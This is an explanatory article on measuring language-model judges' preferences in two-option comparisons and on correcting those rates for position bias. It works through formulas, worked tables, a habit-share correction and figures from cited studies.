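# Correcting preference rates for position bias when a language model chooses between two options

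## What goes wrong when a judge keeps picking the first option?

Researchers often measure what a large language model prefers by showing it two options and asking it to pick one. The model acts as the judge, and its preference rate is the share of trials in which it picks one kind of option. Many judges have a position bias, which means they tend to choose an option because of where it appears in the prompt. The bias usually favours the first option, and it can hide how strongly the judge prefers one kind of option. Different corrections applied to the same set of choices can turn a measured preference of 58% into anything from 62% to 74%, because each assumes something different about how position and content combine in a choice.

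### The two-option test

The design comes from experimental psychology, where it is called two-alternative forced choice. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022) describes trials that each present two stimuli, one of each type, and require the participant to indicate which is which. With yes-or-no questions, some people say "yes" more readily than others, but here participants can't name one type too often because every trial contains exactly one of each. They can still favour one side, and this position bias is the response bias that Düvel and Kopiez associate with forced choice.

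The most common use of two-option choices with language models is grading. In *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, by Wei, He and colleagues (2024), two models answer the same questions and a judge model, standing in for human graders, picks the better answer to each. A model's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer. Other researchers use the format to look for a model's own preferences. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave judges two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked which product to recommend. They did the same with scientific abstracts and film plots. *Utility Engineering* (2025) extends the format to states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", with models instructed to answer only "A" or "B".

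In each case, the target option is the kind whose preference rate the researcher wants to know. For Laurito and colleagues, it is the model-written text. In a win-rate comparison, it is the answer from one of the two models.

### Place and label

In a prompt like the one in *Utility Engineering*, the first option is labeled "Option A", so a judge that answers "A" too often may be responding to the option's position or to its label.

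Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position on multiple-choice exam questions. They shuffled the letters, so that "B" could mark an option in any position, and in a second experiment they removed the letters. They measured how much a model's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, this variation was 5.5 with the normal letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with none. They concluded that the letters were a main cause of the bias, and that position also had a real but irregular effect, since some models, such as Llama-30B, kept a pronounced bias without the letters.

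Two papers challenge that conclusion. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) found the evidence from shuffling inconclusive because the bias changed by very different amounts across models, and it still changed unpredictably when rare symbols replaced the letters. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models wrote multiple-choice questions, and removing the labels moved the correct answers further towards first place. Writing a question is a different task from answering one, but the result makes it hard to attribute all of the bias to the letters.

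Someone who only wants a preference rate can leave much of this dispute open. If "A" always marks the first place, swapping the two texts changes each text's place and letter together, so a single measured bias covers both. "Position" can then mean the place together with any label fixed to it. A more careful design also randomises the labels. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes one that shows every pair in both orders and uses randomised identifiers for the items.

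### Four rates from two orders

A design has balanced order when every pair appears equally often in each of its two orders. Two rates then describe the judge's behaviour:

- a is the share of trials in which the judge chooses the target when the target stands first;
- b is the share in which it chooses the target when the target stands second.

The raw share, r, is the share of all balanced trials in which the judge chooses the target. Since half the trials use each order, r = (a + b)/2.

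The first-choice rate, f, is the share of all balanced trials in which the judge chooses the option shown first. When the target is shown first, the judge chooses it at rate a. When the target is shown second, the judge chooses the other option at rate 1 - b. The average of these two rates is f = (1 + a - b)/2.

Adding r and f makes b cancel and leaves a + 1/2. Subtracting f from r makes a cancel and leaves b - 1/2. So:

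a = r + f - 1/2

b = r - f + 1/2

The pair (r, f) therefore contains the same information as the pair (a, b). Some researchers report the gap a - b instead of f, which is the same measure on a different scale because f = 1/2 + (a - b)/2. Wei and colleagues define position bias as this gap, with the answer that people preferred as the target.

Consider a constructed data set with 110 independent trials in each order. The judge chooses the target in 58% of all trials and the first-shown option in 80%. Then a = 0.58 + 0.80 - 0.50 = 0.88, and b = 0.58 - 0.80 + 0.50 = 0.28. The nearest whole numbers of trials are these:

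| | Judge chooses the target | Judge chooses the other option | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first | 97 | 13 | 110 |
| Target second | 31 | 79 | 110 |
| Both orders | 128 | 92 | 220 |

The judge takes the first-shown option in 97 + 79 = 176 trials, which is 80% of 220.

A first-choice rate of 0.80 is high but plausible. *AI-AI Bias*, a 2024 preprint by Laurito, Davis and colleagues, reports rates of 75% for GPT-4 and 83% for Llama-3-70b on product descriptions. A rate of 0.80 would be unusual for the strongest current models, because *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that position hardly matters once a model reasons at length before answering. Models with fewer than 32 billion parameters generally remain more prone to position bias.

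The figures 58% and 80% also appear together in an example by Laurito and colleagues. In the data set above, 80% is the share of all choices that went to the first option. In their example, it is the share of trials in which a hypothetical model picks whatever comes first. In the other 20%, the model picks the model-written text 90% of the time, and its overall rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. This calculation works only if the model ignores content in the 80%, so that half of those choices land on the model-written text because the order is balanced. Half of its choices in the other 20% would also fall on the first option, so its observed first-option rate would be f = 0.90.

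### When the order is not balanced

If a researcher always puts the target first, the measured rate is a, or 0.88, which looks like a strong preference for the target. If the target always comes second, the rate is 0.28, and the same judge, given the same texts, seems to prefer the other option.

Smaller imbalances in the order shift the measured rate proportionately less. If the target stands first in a share s of the trials, the measured rate is sa + (1 - s)b, where a and b are the rates at which the target is chosen when it stands first and second. For these data, that is 0.28 + 0.60s, so putting the target first in 60% of trials instead of 50% raises the result from 0.58 to 0.64. Tossing a coin for the order of each trial avoids systematic error, but over 220 tosses the split will typically miss one half by about three percentage points, which moves the measured rate by about two points.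 Showing every pair in both orders removes this error too.

Zheng and colleagues deliberately produced the effect with four options instead of two. Moving every correct answer to position A raised Llama-30B's score on MMLU from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%, although the model's knowledge was the same in both cases.

Experiments on people have the same problem. In *Differences in perceptual latency estimated from judgments of temporal order*, observers compared two time intervals, and the standard interval always came first. The researchers acknowledge that this could have biased the judgments, and that a random order could have avoided the bias. In *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015) analyse the effect of such a bias when an observer has to detect a faint signal in one of two intervals.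 An observer who is equally sensitive in both intervals but favours one of them gets more answers right when the signal is in that interval than when it is in the other. Those two success rates are the human counterparts of a and b.

### What balancing fixes and what it leaves

The most extreme judge chooses the first-shown option every time, so a = 1 and b = 0. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which infers willingness to pay from models' choices, found that Llama 3.2 3B behaved this way. If the target is always shown first, such a judge appears to prefer it 100% of the time. Balancing the order brings the rate to exactly 0.50, whatever the target is, so the position bias no longer looks like a preference for the target.

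Researchers sometimes treat balancing the order of the options as a sufficient remedy for position bias. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in which people chose between two proposals for regulating AI, respondents picked the first-listed proposal 55.8% of the time. According to the survey's analysis, this does not affect the estimates, because every feature of a proposal appeared equally often in both places. Balancing did prevent any feature from gaining an advantage from its place. But in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) object to the general practice of pooling the two orders unless performance is the same in both. For the judge above, the two orders differ by 60 percentage points, so a raw share of 0.58 does not describe its behaviour in either order.

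The damage that remains has a definite direction: it pulls real preferences towards 0.50. Rearranging the definition of r shows why:

r - 1/2 = [a - (1 - b)]/2

Here a is how often the judge picks the first option when the target is first, and 1 - b is how often it picks the first option when the other option is first. In the running data these are 88% and 72%. The judge picks the target 16 points more often than the other option when each is first, and r exceeds 0.50 by half of that, or 8 points. A judge with a strong position bias picks the first option most of the time regardless of what it is, so the content of the options has little effect on its choice.

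How little room is a matter of arithmetic. Since a is a share, it cannot exceed 1. Putting a = r + f - 1/2 into that condition gives a ceiling:

r ≤ 1.5 - f

When f = 0.80, a judge's raw share r cannot exceed 0.70, even if the judge picks the target every time it comes first (a = 1, b = 0.40). A raw share of 0.58 is therefore out of a possible 0.70. Because b cannot be negative, r also cannot fall below f - 0.5, which is 0.30 here. At f = 0.95, r must lie between 0.45 and 0.55. For the survey respondents, f = 0.558 and the ceiling is 0.94, so the reassurance about balanced order does little harm there. When a judge favours the second position instead, r lies between 0.5 - f and 0.5 + f.

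Readers can also use the ceiling to check published numbers. In their preprint, Laurito and colleagues report that Llama-3-70b picked the first option in 83% of 880 product trials, which caps its raw share at 0.67. But they also report four rates at which it chose model-written product descriptions, 0.64, 0.59, 0.89 and 0.79, which average 0.73. These figures cannot all describe the same balanced trials with equal numbers behind each of the four rates. Either the first-choice rate covers a different set of trials, or one of the figures is wrong.

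### Why 0.50 still means no preference

Position bias shrinks a preference, but under fairly weak assumptions it doesn't create or reverse one. The main assumption is that the judge's bias toward a position is the same whichever option is there.

If such a judge has no preference between the options, it picks the first one at the same rate, c, in both orders. The target then wins at rate c when it is first and 1 - c when it is second, which averages to 0.50 whatever c is. If the judge prefers the target, the target wins more often when it is first (a) than the other option does when it is first (1 - b), so the average, r, is greater than 0.50. By the same reasoning, r is less than 0.50 if the judge prefers the other option.

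Apart from sampling error, then, the 58% in the running data is already enough to conclude that the judge prefers the target. A correction based on such a model moves the estimate further above 0.50, so it changes the size of the preference but not its direction.

The rule fails for a judge that always picks the first option (f = 1). The ceiling and floor on its score are both 0.50, so it scores 0.50 whether or not it has a preference, and its choices hold no information about content. This matters for work such as *Utility Engineering*, which presents each pair in both orders and adds up the counts to obtain an underlying distribution over outcomes. A model that always answers "A" gets a 50-50 split on every pair, as does a truly indifferent model, and only the first-choice rate distinguishes them.

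Symmetry can also fail. Suppose a judge picks the first text mainly when that text is long, and the target texts tend to be longer. The position bias then depends on which text comes first, and r can rise above 0.50 even if the judge would be indifferent without that bias. Whether this counts as a preference for the target is partly a matter of definition, but the argument above does not cover it.

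### Why the raw share alone is not enough

The same raw share can come from very different judges. All three of these choose the target in 58% of balanced trials:

| First-choice rate (f) | Target first (a) | Target second (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

The judge in the top row has no overall position bias, so its preference rate is 58%. The judge in the bottom row picks the target every time it is listed first, so its raw share is as high as its position bias allows. Both judges have a raw share of 0.58, so any formula that uses only that number gives them the same result. A correction has to estimate both the strength of the preference and the strength of the position bias, so it needs two measurements, either a and b or r and f. A published preference rate can't be corrected afterwards unless it is reported with a first-choice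 rate or a breakdown by order.

Discarding unusable answers can skew the preference rate. Laurito and colleagues discarded trials in which the judge made no clear choice, including 44 of 220 for GPT-3.5 on product descriptions. If one order loses more trials than the other, a share computed over all remaining trials gives more weight to the order that kept more. Computing a and b within each order first and then averaging them corrects this.

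## How strong is position bias in language-model judges?

In measurements, language-model judges have picked the first option at rates from below 0.10 to above 0.99. Some judges favour the second option as strongly as others favour the first, and the same judge can behave differently on two tasks. Newer models still show the bias. On one hard test from October 2026, the strongest judges picked the better option in one order but not the other for about one pair in six.

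Researchers report the size of position bias on several incompatible scales, so most of the figures below need converting to f, a or b before comparison.

### Three measures from a study of 15 judges

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, put 15 judges through two benchmarks, with more than 150,000 evaluations in all. On MTBench, a set of 80 conversational questions, each judge compared answers from 30 models with the answer of one fixed model and had to name a winner. On DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, the judge could also declare a tie. Every pair appeared in both orders. The judges were models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, so the scores are now history, but the three measures apply to any judge:

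- Repetition stability: give the judge the same prompt several times, take the share of its most common answer, and average over prompts.
- Position consistency: the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict stays with the same answer after a swap. The remaining pairs are flips.
- Preference fairness: the direction of the flips, from -1 (every pair flips towards whatever is first) to +1 (every pair flips towards whatever is second).

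The published formula for preference fairness looks complicated, but it simplifies. Let P be the number of pairs on which the judge favours the first place and R the number on which it favours the second. The raw score is R × R/(R + P) - P × P/(R + P), which equals R - P. Rescaling then divides by the number of pairs. In a two-option test, a consistent pair contributes one first pick in two trials, a flip towards first place contributes two, and a flip towards second place contributes none. Therefore:

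f = (1 - preference fairness)/2

GPT-4o scored -0.12 on MTBench, which gives f = 0.56. Claude 3 Sonnet clearly favoured the second answer, scoring +0.32, which gives f = 0.34.

A first-choice rate f near one half rules out a strong net lean towards either position, but not frequent flips. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a preference fairness of 0.06, which gives f = 0.47, but its position consistency was only 0.70. It flipped on 30% of pairs, choosing the second position in both orders on 18% and the first on 12%, so the two kinds of flip mostly cancelled out in f.

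Some flips could be random, so Shi and colleagues measured repetition stability, which is how consistently a judge answers the same prompt. They read values above 0.85 as evidence that position bias is not random variation. That threshold is lenient, because they repeated each prompt three times, and a judge that tossed a coin between two options would score 0.75 on average. A score of 0.85 means that the three answers disagreed on 45% of prompts. The argument is much stronger for GPT-4, whose score of 0.97 on MTBench implies disagreement on about 9% of prompts, while swapping the order flipped its choice on 18% of pairs. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political-science replications, provides a cleaner comparison. Repeating identical requests produced the same winner 98.6% of the time, while swapping the order changed the winner on 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another.

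### Close pairs flip most

Shi and colleagues' main finding is that flips depend on the quality gap between the answers. Judges mostly kept their verdicts after a swap when one model's answers usually beat the other's, but they were less consistent when the two models were about equal. This pattern held for each judge separately and on both benchmarks. Prompt length had very little effect.

Consistency is high at large quality gaps partly because of how the gap is defined. Shi and colleagues had no outside measure of quality, so they calculated a model's win rate from the judge's own verdicts, counting each flip as half a win, and defined the gap as the distance between that rate and one half. In a two-option test, the win rate is the raw share r, and the gap is the absolute value of r - 1/2. Flips add equally to both sides, so only consistent verdicts can create a gap, and the gap cannot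 exceed half the position consistency. For example, a judge that gives the same verdict in both orders on 60% of pairs cannot show a gap above 0.30.

The dip at small gaps is still a real finding, because the formula allows a judge to award half the pairs to each model and never flip. Pairs that the 15 judges disagreed on were also more prone to position bias, and this comparison doesn't rely on one judge's win rate. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answers on 60–69% of the pairs where they held their verdict, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where they flipped, counting only the verdict from one order.

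Position has the most influence on pairs where the two options are equally good and differ only in type. These are often the pairs of most interest to anyone measuring a preference.

### Which way judges lean

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, estimated the direction of the bias for 15 judges. They built sets of 30 answers to factual questions, with known numbers of true and false statements, and collected a verdict on every pair in both orders. They then fitted a model with a position term, which measures the pull of the first place in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 - p). If the two answers are equally good and equally elaborate, a judge with position term β picks the first at the rate

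f = 1/(1 + e^(-β))

Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B had a position term of +1.08, so f = 0.75. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite had a term of -1.30, so f = 0.21. Ten of the 15 terms were positive and five were negative, with a few close to zero. The size of the term did not follow the model's ability in any simple way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-pro both identified the best answers perfectly, but their terms were +1.42 and +0.01 respectively.

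The most extreme judge comes from data that *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed to study how position bias distorts estimates of a judge's sensitivity to quality. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first response in more than 99% of its judgments on pairs shown in both orders. With f at 0.99, the ceiling and floor from the previous section confine its raw share to between 0.49 and 0.51, regardless of the responses' content. In the same data, Llama-4-Scout strongly favoured the second response. *OSCAR* reports a net first-place preference D, the rate of first picks minus the rate of second picks between equally good responses, so f = (1 + D)/2.

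| Judge | Source | Published figure | Pairs | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Liu and colleagues | over 99% first picks | all swapped pairs | over 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Xu and colleagues | position term +1.42 | equally good | 0.81 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | Xu and colleagues | position term +1.08 | equally good | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.1 | Xu and colleagues | position term +0.95 | equally good | 0.72 |
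| GPT-4o | Shi and colleagues | preference fairness -0.12 | all MTBench pairs | 0.56 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Shi and colleagues | preference fairness +0.32 | all MTBench pairs | 0.34 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | Xu and colleagues | position term -1.30 | equally good | 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Scout | Liu and colleagues | D = -0.71 | equally good | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-chat | Xu and colleagues | position term -2.40 | equally good | 0.08 |

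The fifth column needs to be read with the fourth, because bias is strongest on equally good pairs and the same judge looks less biased on a mixed set. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, if the target is better by 3 units of log-odds, the fitted model gives a = 0.99 and b = 0.83, so f falls from 0.81 to 0.58 although the position term hasn't changed. A constant pull towards one position decides close cases but rarely overturns clear ones, which is also a simple explanation for the quality-gap finding.

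Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on equally good pairs was 0.81, close to the 0.80 in the running data. But Xu and colleagues describe limiting each answer to 16 tokens (word fragments), which leaves little room for written reasoning.

The direction of the bias also changes with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position term of only +0.05 in the factual-answer test, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports -2.35 for the same model on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries. In 908 order-sensitive cases on that benchmark, the model chose the second summary both times in 794 and the first both times in one. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where eight judges compared answers containing advertisements, most favoured the second version, so even the general tendency to favour the first is not reliable. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports that the direction can also change within a task. Models comparing options such as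 résumés favoured the first when all the options were good and later ones when quality was lower. A single position term for a whole data set may therefore average over opposite biases.

### Do the strongest judges still flip?

Language-model judges do show position bias, at least on hard pairs. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave judges 1,858 pairs of plans for machine-learning experiments. One plan in each pair came from a published paper, and the other was the same plan with a planted flaw, usually an edit to about 2% of the text. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the sounder plan each time.

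If the original plan is the target, the accuracy averaged over both orders is the raw share r. A pair that the judge gets right in only one order adds half as much to r as a pair it gets right in both. The share of one-order successes is therefore twice the difference between r and the share of pairs it gets right in both orders. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, the best judges in the test, had r of 86–88% and were right in both orders on 78–79% of pairs. That leaves roughly 17% on which the order decided whether they were right. (Fable 5 declined 7.8% of the pairs, and its score uses Opus 5's answers for those.)

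An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, did far worse. It was right in both orders on 43% of pairs and in exactly one order on 871 pairs, or 47%. Ebadian and colleagues found that these one-order successes often came when the original was first. If they all came in that order, a would be 0.90 and b would be 0.43, giving f = 0.73. This is an upper limit, because any successes in the other order would lower f. The same calculation gives a limit of about 0.60 for Opus 5.

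These rates would be lower on an ordinary sample. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models had solved in both orders, and their human reviewers judged only an estimated 86% of the pairs valid, so some of the rest may have no clear right answer. But many judges still changed their choice when the order was swapped, even with generous reasoning settings. The finding in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that position hardly matters after long reasoning may therefore hold for many tasks but not for difficult ones.

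Ebadian and colleagues also tested whether the judge was just picking the first plan when it chose correctly in only one order. They had another model check whether the judge's reasoning in that order identified the planted flaw. Opus 4.6's reasoning did so in 92% of cases. This suggests that the judge was using the plans' content, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the two plans were almost identical. A judge that picked the first plan and then looked for reasons would probably end up discussing the one passage that differed.

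GPT-5.4's measured position bias varies widely with the pairs it judges. On the experiment plans, it was right in only one order on 299 pairs, or 16%. In *LLMAdBench*, it was the only one of the eight judges with no detectable lean in either of the two conditions. But when @LechMazur (2026) had models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, GPT-5.4 flipped on 66% of the pairs where it gave decisive verdicts, the worst result in a benchmark whose median was 45%. The texts in a pair were nearly the same in both the story and experiment tests. One likely reason for the difference is that the experiment plans contained a real flaw to find, while the edited stories may have given the judge little reason to prefer either. Researchers therefore have to estimate the two rates a and b from the pairs under study, rather than reuse published rates from other pairs.

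### Scoring one option at a time

Scoring each option separately seems to avoid position bias, since the judge never sees the options in an order, but it can reduce accuracy. When Ebadian and colleagues had judges score each plan alone from 0 to 100, every judge was less accurate than in the paired test, by 4 to 19 percentage points.

Position bias can also affect judges that grade on a scale. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that list the possible scores with a description of each, which makes grading a kind of multiple-choice question. It tested six open-weight judges (models whose parameters anyone can download) on a five-point scale, listing the scores in ten orders so that each score appeared in each place twice. A judge without position bias would choose each place 20% of the time. On SummEval, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 27.8%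 of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B chose the first place 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%, while GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time.

These deviations are small compared with an f of 0.80, but they affect rankings. Changing only the order of the listed scores changed the top-ranked candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging over several orders brought the scores closer to human ratings, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias. The first three orders produced about two-thirds of the improvement seen with ten.

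## How is a preference recovered by treating first picks as a habit?

The simplest correction for position bias treats some of the judge's first picks as a habit. It assumes that the judge takes the first option regardless of content in a share h of trials, called the habit share. In the remaining trials, the judge responds only to content and chooses the target with probability p. The corrected share is p, the rate at which the judge would choose the target without the habit. In the running data, the raw share is 0.58 and the first-choice rate is 0.80, which gives a habit share of 0.60 and a corrected share of 0.70.

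### From two rates to a corrected share

A judge can choose a target in first place out of habit or because of its content. It can choose a target in second place only because of its content. The two rates are therefore:

a = h + (1 - h)p

b = (1 - h)p

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves h = a - b. Since f = (1 + a - b)/2, this is the same as

h = 2f - 1

For the running data, the habit share is h = 2 × 0.80 - 1 = 0.60. This is lower than the first-choice rate because the judge sometimes picks the first option for its content. In a balanced design, half of the content-based choices go to the first option, so the 80% consists of 60% habit plus half of the remaining 40%.

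Averaging a and b gives r = h/2 + (1 - h)p. Subtracting 1/2 from both sides turns this into r - 1/2 = (1 - h)(p - 1/2), so

p = 1/2 + (r - 1/2)/(1 - h)

The habit multiplies the preference's distance from 0.50 by 1 - h, so dividing the observed distance by 1 - h recovers the original. In the running example, 0.08/0.40 = 0.20, so p = 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70.

The first-choice rate matters a great deal. Three judges with the same raw share of 0.58 but first-choice rates of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.92 have corrected shares of 0.58, 0.70 and 1.00. The result can never exceed 1 or fall below 0, because the formula amounts to finding where the raw share lies between its floor and its ceiling. At f = 0.80 those limits are 0.30 and 0.70, and 0.58 is 70% of the way up. (It is a coincidence that the ceiling is also 0.70.)

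A gap between two raw shares shrinks by the same factor. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open-weight models compared answers from those same families, with every pair shown in both orders. Support for a family's answers was 6.7 percentage points higher when the judge came from that family. The judges picked the first answer 77.8% of the time, so h is about 0.56 and the gap without the habit would be about 15 points. This estimate is rough because it uses one habit share for all four families, while the share of pairs whose winner changed with the order ranged from 42% for Qwen to 79% for Gemma.

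### A check by hand

Under the habit model, the judge never picks the second option out of habit. The second picks are therefore a clean sample of its content-based choices, and p is simply the target's share among them:

p = b/(b + 1 - a)

Here 1 - a is the rate at which the judge picks the other option from second place. The running data contain 44 second picks, 31 of the target and 13 of the other option, so the target's share is 31/44 = 0.705. This differs slightly from 0.70 because the counts are rounded to whole trials.

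The same reasoning applies to the first picks. Content-based choices land equally often in both positions, so the 44 second picks imply another 44 content-based choices among the first picks, with the same split. The remaining first picks come from habit.

| | Picked from second place | Picked from first place | First picks due to content | First picks due to habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 31 | 97 | 31 | 66 |
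| Other option | 13 | 79 | 13 | 66 |
| Total | 44 | 176 | 44 | 132 |

The 132 habitual picks are 60% of the 220 trials, and they fall equally on the target and the other option. This check takes a few seconds with a table of choices by order, and it also shows that the corrected share depends on only 44 of the trials.

### When the judge favours the second option

For a judge that takes the second option out of habit, the two equations exchange their habit terms:

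a = (1 - h)p

b = h + (1 - h)p

The habit share is now h = b - a = 1 - 2f. The formula for p stays the same, but the hand check uses first picks instead of second picks. A judge with f = 0.20 and r = 0.58 also has a corrected share of 0.70.

Some recent judges need this form. *BayesJudge* reports 329 order-sensitive cases for GPT-4o-mini on news summaries. The model chose the summary listed second both times in 273 of these cases and the one listed first both times in 27.

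*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) derives the exact relation between flips and position totals for multiple-choice questions in balanced order. With two options, and with every flip going to the first, the relation is f = (1 - flip rate)/2 + flip rate. The flip rate is then 2f - 1, which is the habit share. Many data sets contain flips in both directions, and for those 2f - 1 is only a net figure.

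If some flips favor the second option, they cancel flips that favor the first, and 2f - 1 understates how often position decides the outcome. In the study of 15 judges, GPT-3.5-Turbo flipped on 30% of conversational pairs, but its f of 0.47 would give a habit share of only 0.06 in absolute value.

### First picks in the AI-AI bias study

Laurito and colleagues compared human and model-written texts for 109 product listings, 100 scientific papers and 250 film plots. To try to keep the comparison fair, they had the models write product descriptions from a list of features, without seeing the original prose. They also had the models write abstracts of roughly the original length, because the abstracts otherwise ran two to three times longer. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and answered in its own words. A second query then identified which item it had chosen.

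The judges usually preferred the model-written text, and did so more often than people did. When GPT-4 had written the competing texts, the judges chose its product descriptions 89% of the time, while human raters chose them 36% of the time. The figures were 78% and 61% for abstracts, and 70% and 58% for films. The human baseline is limited because it comes from only 13 research assistants in total.

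Laurito and colleagues also counted how often each judge chose the first item. The table below gives this rate as a percentage, followed in brackets by the habit share it implies. "Second" marks a lean towards the second item.

| Judge | Products | Abstracts | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 56.8% (0.14) | 40.2% (0.20, second) | 54.2% (0.08) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.2% (0.46) | 58.1% (0.16) | 67.7% (0.35) |
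| Mixtral-8x22B | 53.6% (0.07) | 53.5% (0.07) | 69.8% (0.40) |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.6% (0.07, second) | 54.6% (0.09) | 49.3% (0.01, second) |
| GPT-4 | 56.7% (0.13) | 46.9% (0.06, second) | 73.5% (0.47) |

(The article's text gives GPT-3.5 a rate of about 69% on products, which contradicts the 46.6% in its own table.)

In most cells the habit is too weak to matter much, but it matters for Llama-3.1-70B on products and for three of the five judges on films. Correcting for it would put GPT-4's preference on films 1.9 times as far from 50%, but would hardly change GPT-3.5's.

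The published preference rates do not include this correction. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that position bias may still hide part of the preference after averaging over both orders, and that accounting for it could strengthen their conclusion for some models. Correcting for the habit also makes the measured preference stronger, since it always moves a rate away from 50%. Liu and colleagues reach a similar view using a different model of position bias. In their model, averaging the orders removes the lean towards one position but still understates how strongly a judge responds to quality.

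### Testing the 80/90/58 example

Laurito and colleagues show how much position bias might hide with their hypothetical judge, which picks the first option in 80% of cases and the model-written text in 90% of the rest. They put its observed rate of choosing model-written text at 58% and its true rate at up to 90%. In the habit model, those figures describe a judge with h = 0.80 and p = 0.90, whose observed first-choice rate would be 0.90.

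Suppose instead that the researcher observes a first-choice rate of 80%. The other 20% of trials are then second picks. If 90% of those go to the model-written text, the hand check confirms that p = 0.90. But h is now 0.60, so a = 0.96, b = 0.36 and the raw share is 0.66. First picks contribute 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 to the raw share, because content-based choices raise the model-written text's share of first picks from 50% to 60%.

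A researcher who observes both 58% and 80% is in neither situation. These are the running data, and the corrected share is 0.70.

| What the 80% and 58% stand for | f | h | r | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% is the habit share, 58% the raw share | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 80% is the first-choice rate, and 90% of second picks are the target | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 80% is the first-choice rate, 58% the raw share | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

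The two meanings of 80% are easy to confuse because the article's tables list first-choice rates, while its example requires a habit share. Using a first-choice rate of 0.80 as h in the formula gives 0.50 + 0.08/0.20 = 0.90, which is twice as far from 50% as the correct preference.

### What the habit model takes for granted

The 70% comes from the 40% of trials in which the judge responded to content. The formula extends it to the other 60%, where the choices carry no information about preference. That is reasonable if the habit occurs at random. But if the judge falls back on the first option only when it cannot tell the two texts apart, then without the habit it would split those trials evenly. Its overall rate would be 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.58, which is the raw share, so no correction would be needed.

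The formula also uses one habit share for every pair. If the habit is stronger on some pairs than others, the corrected share becomes a weighted average in which each pair's preference counts in proportion to 1 - h. This is harmless when the strength of the habit is unrelated to the preference, but it skews the result when the habit is strongest on close pairs. Ok and colleagues found that answers flip mostly on questions where a model's two leading options are nearly tied. If the judge has no preference and a habit share of 0.90 on half the pairs, and prefers the target 73% of the time with a habit share of 0.30 on the other half, the pairs together reproduce the running data. The formula then returns 0.70, although the average preference is about 0.61.

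The habit may change direction from pair to pair, as *Fragile Preferences* found when the quality of the options changed. If a judge has a habit share of 0.60 towards the first option on half the pairs and 0.60 towards the second on the rest, its first-choice rate is 0.50. The formula therefore gives a habit share of zero and makes no correction, although the habit has reduced a true preference of 0.70 to a measured 0.58.

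The method also requires the habit to be equally strong whichever option comes first. A judge with no preference in its content-based choices (p = 0.50) produces a = 0.88 and b = 0.28 if its habit share is 0.76 when the target is first and 0.44 when the other option is first. The four counts in the running data fit this judge and one with a uniform habit and a 70% preference equally well.

Finally, a fixed habit operates however bad the first option is, so a judge with h = 0.60 should pick a plainly inferior text at least 60% of the time when it comes first. Perception researchers allow for something similar, called "lapse rates", when they fit curves to people's choices. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) describes these as errors that remain even when the stimulus is strong, and in its model higher incentives reduce them. If language-model judges behave similarly,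 a habit share measured with one prompt may not apply to another that makes the judge consider the options more carefully.

### The old correction for guessing

The equation for the habit share is the same as a century-old formula for scoring exams. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) traces the formula to a 1920 article by McCall, which scored two-option questions as the number right minus the number wrong. If a student knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, getting half of the guesses right, the share of correct answers is x = k + (1 - k)/2, so k = 2x - 1. Replacing "picks the right answer" with "picks the first option" gives h = 2f - 1.

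Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains the general version, in which the score on a test with C choices per question is R - W/(C - 1), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers. A student with 25 right and 12 wrong answers on five-choice questions gets 25 - 12/4 = 22, because 12 wrong answers suggest 15 blind guesses, 3 of which were lucky.

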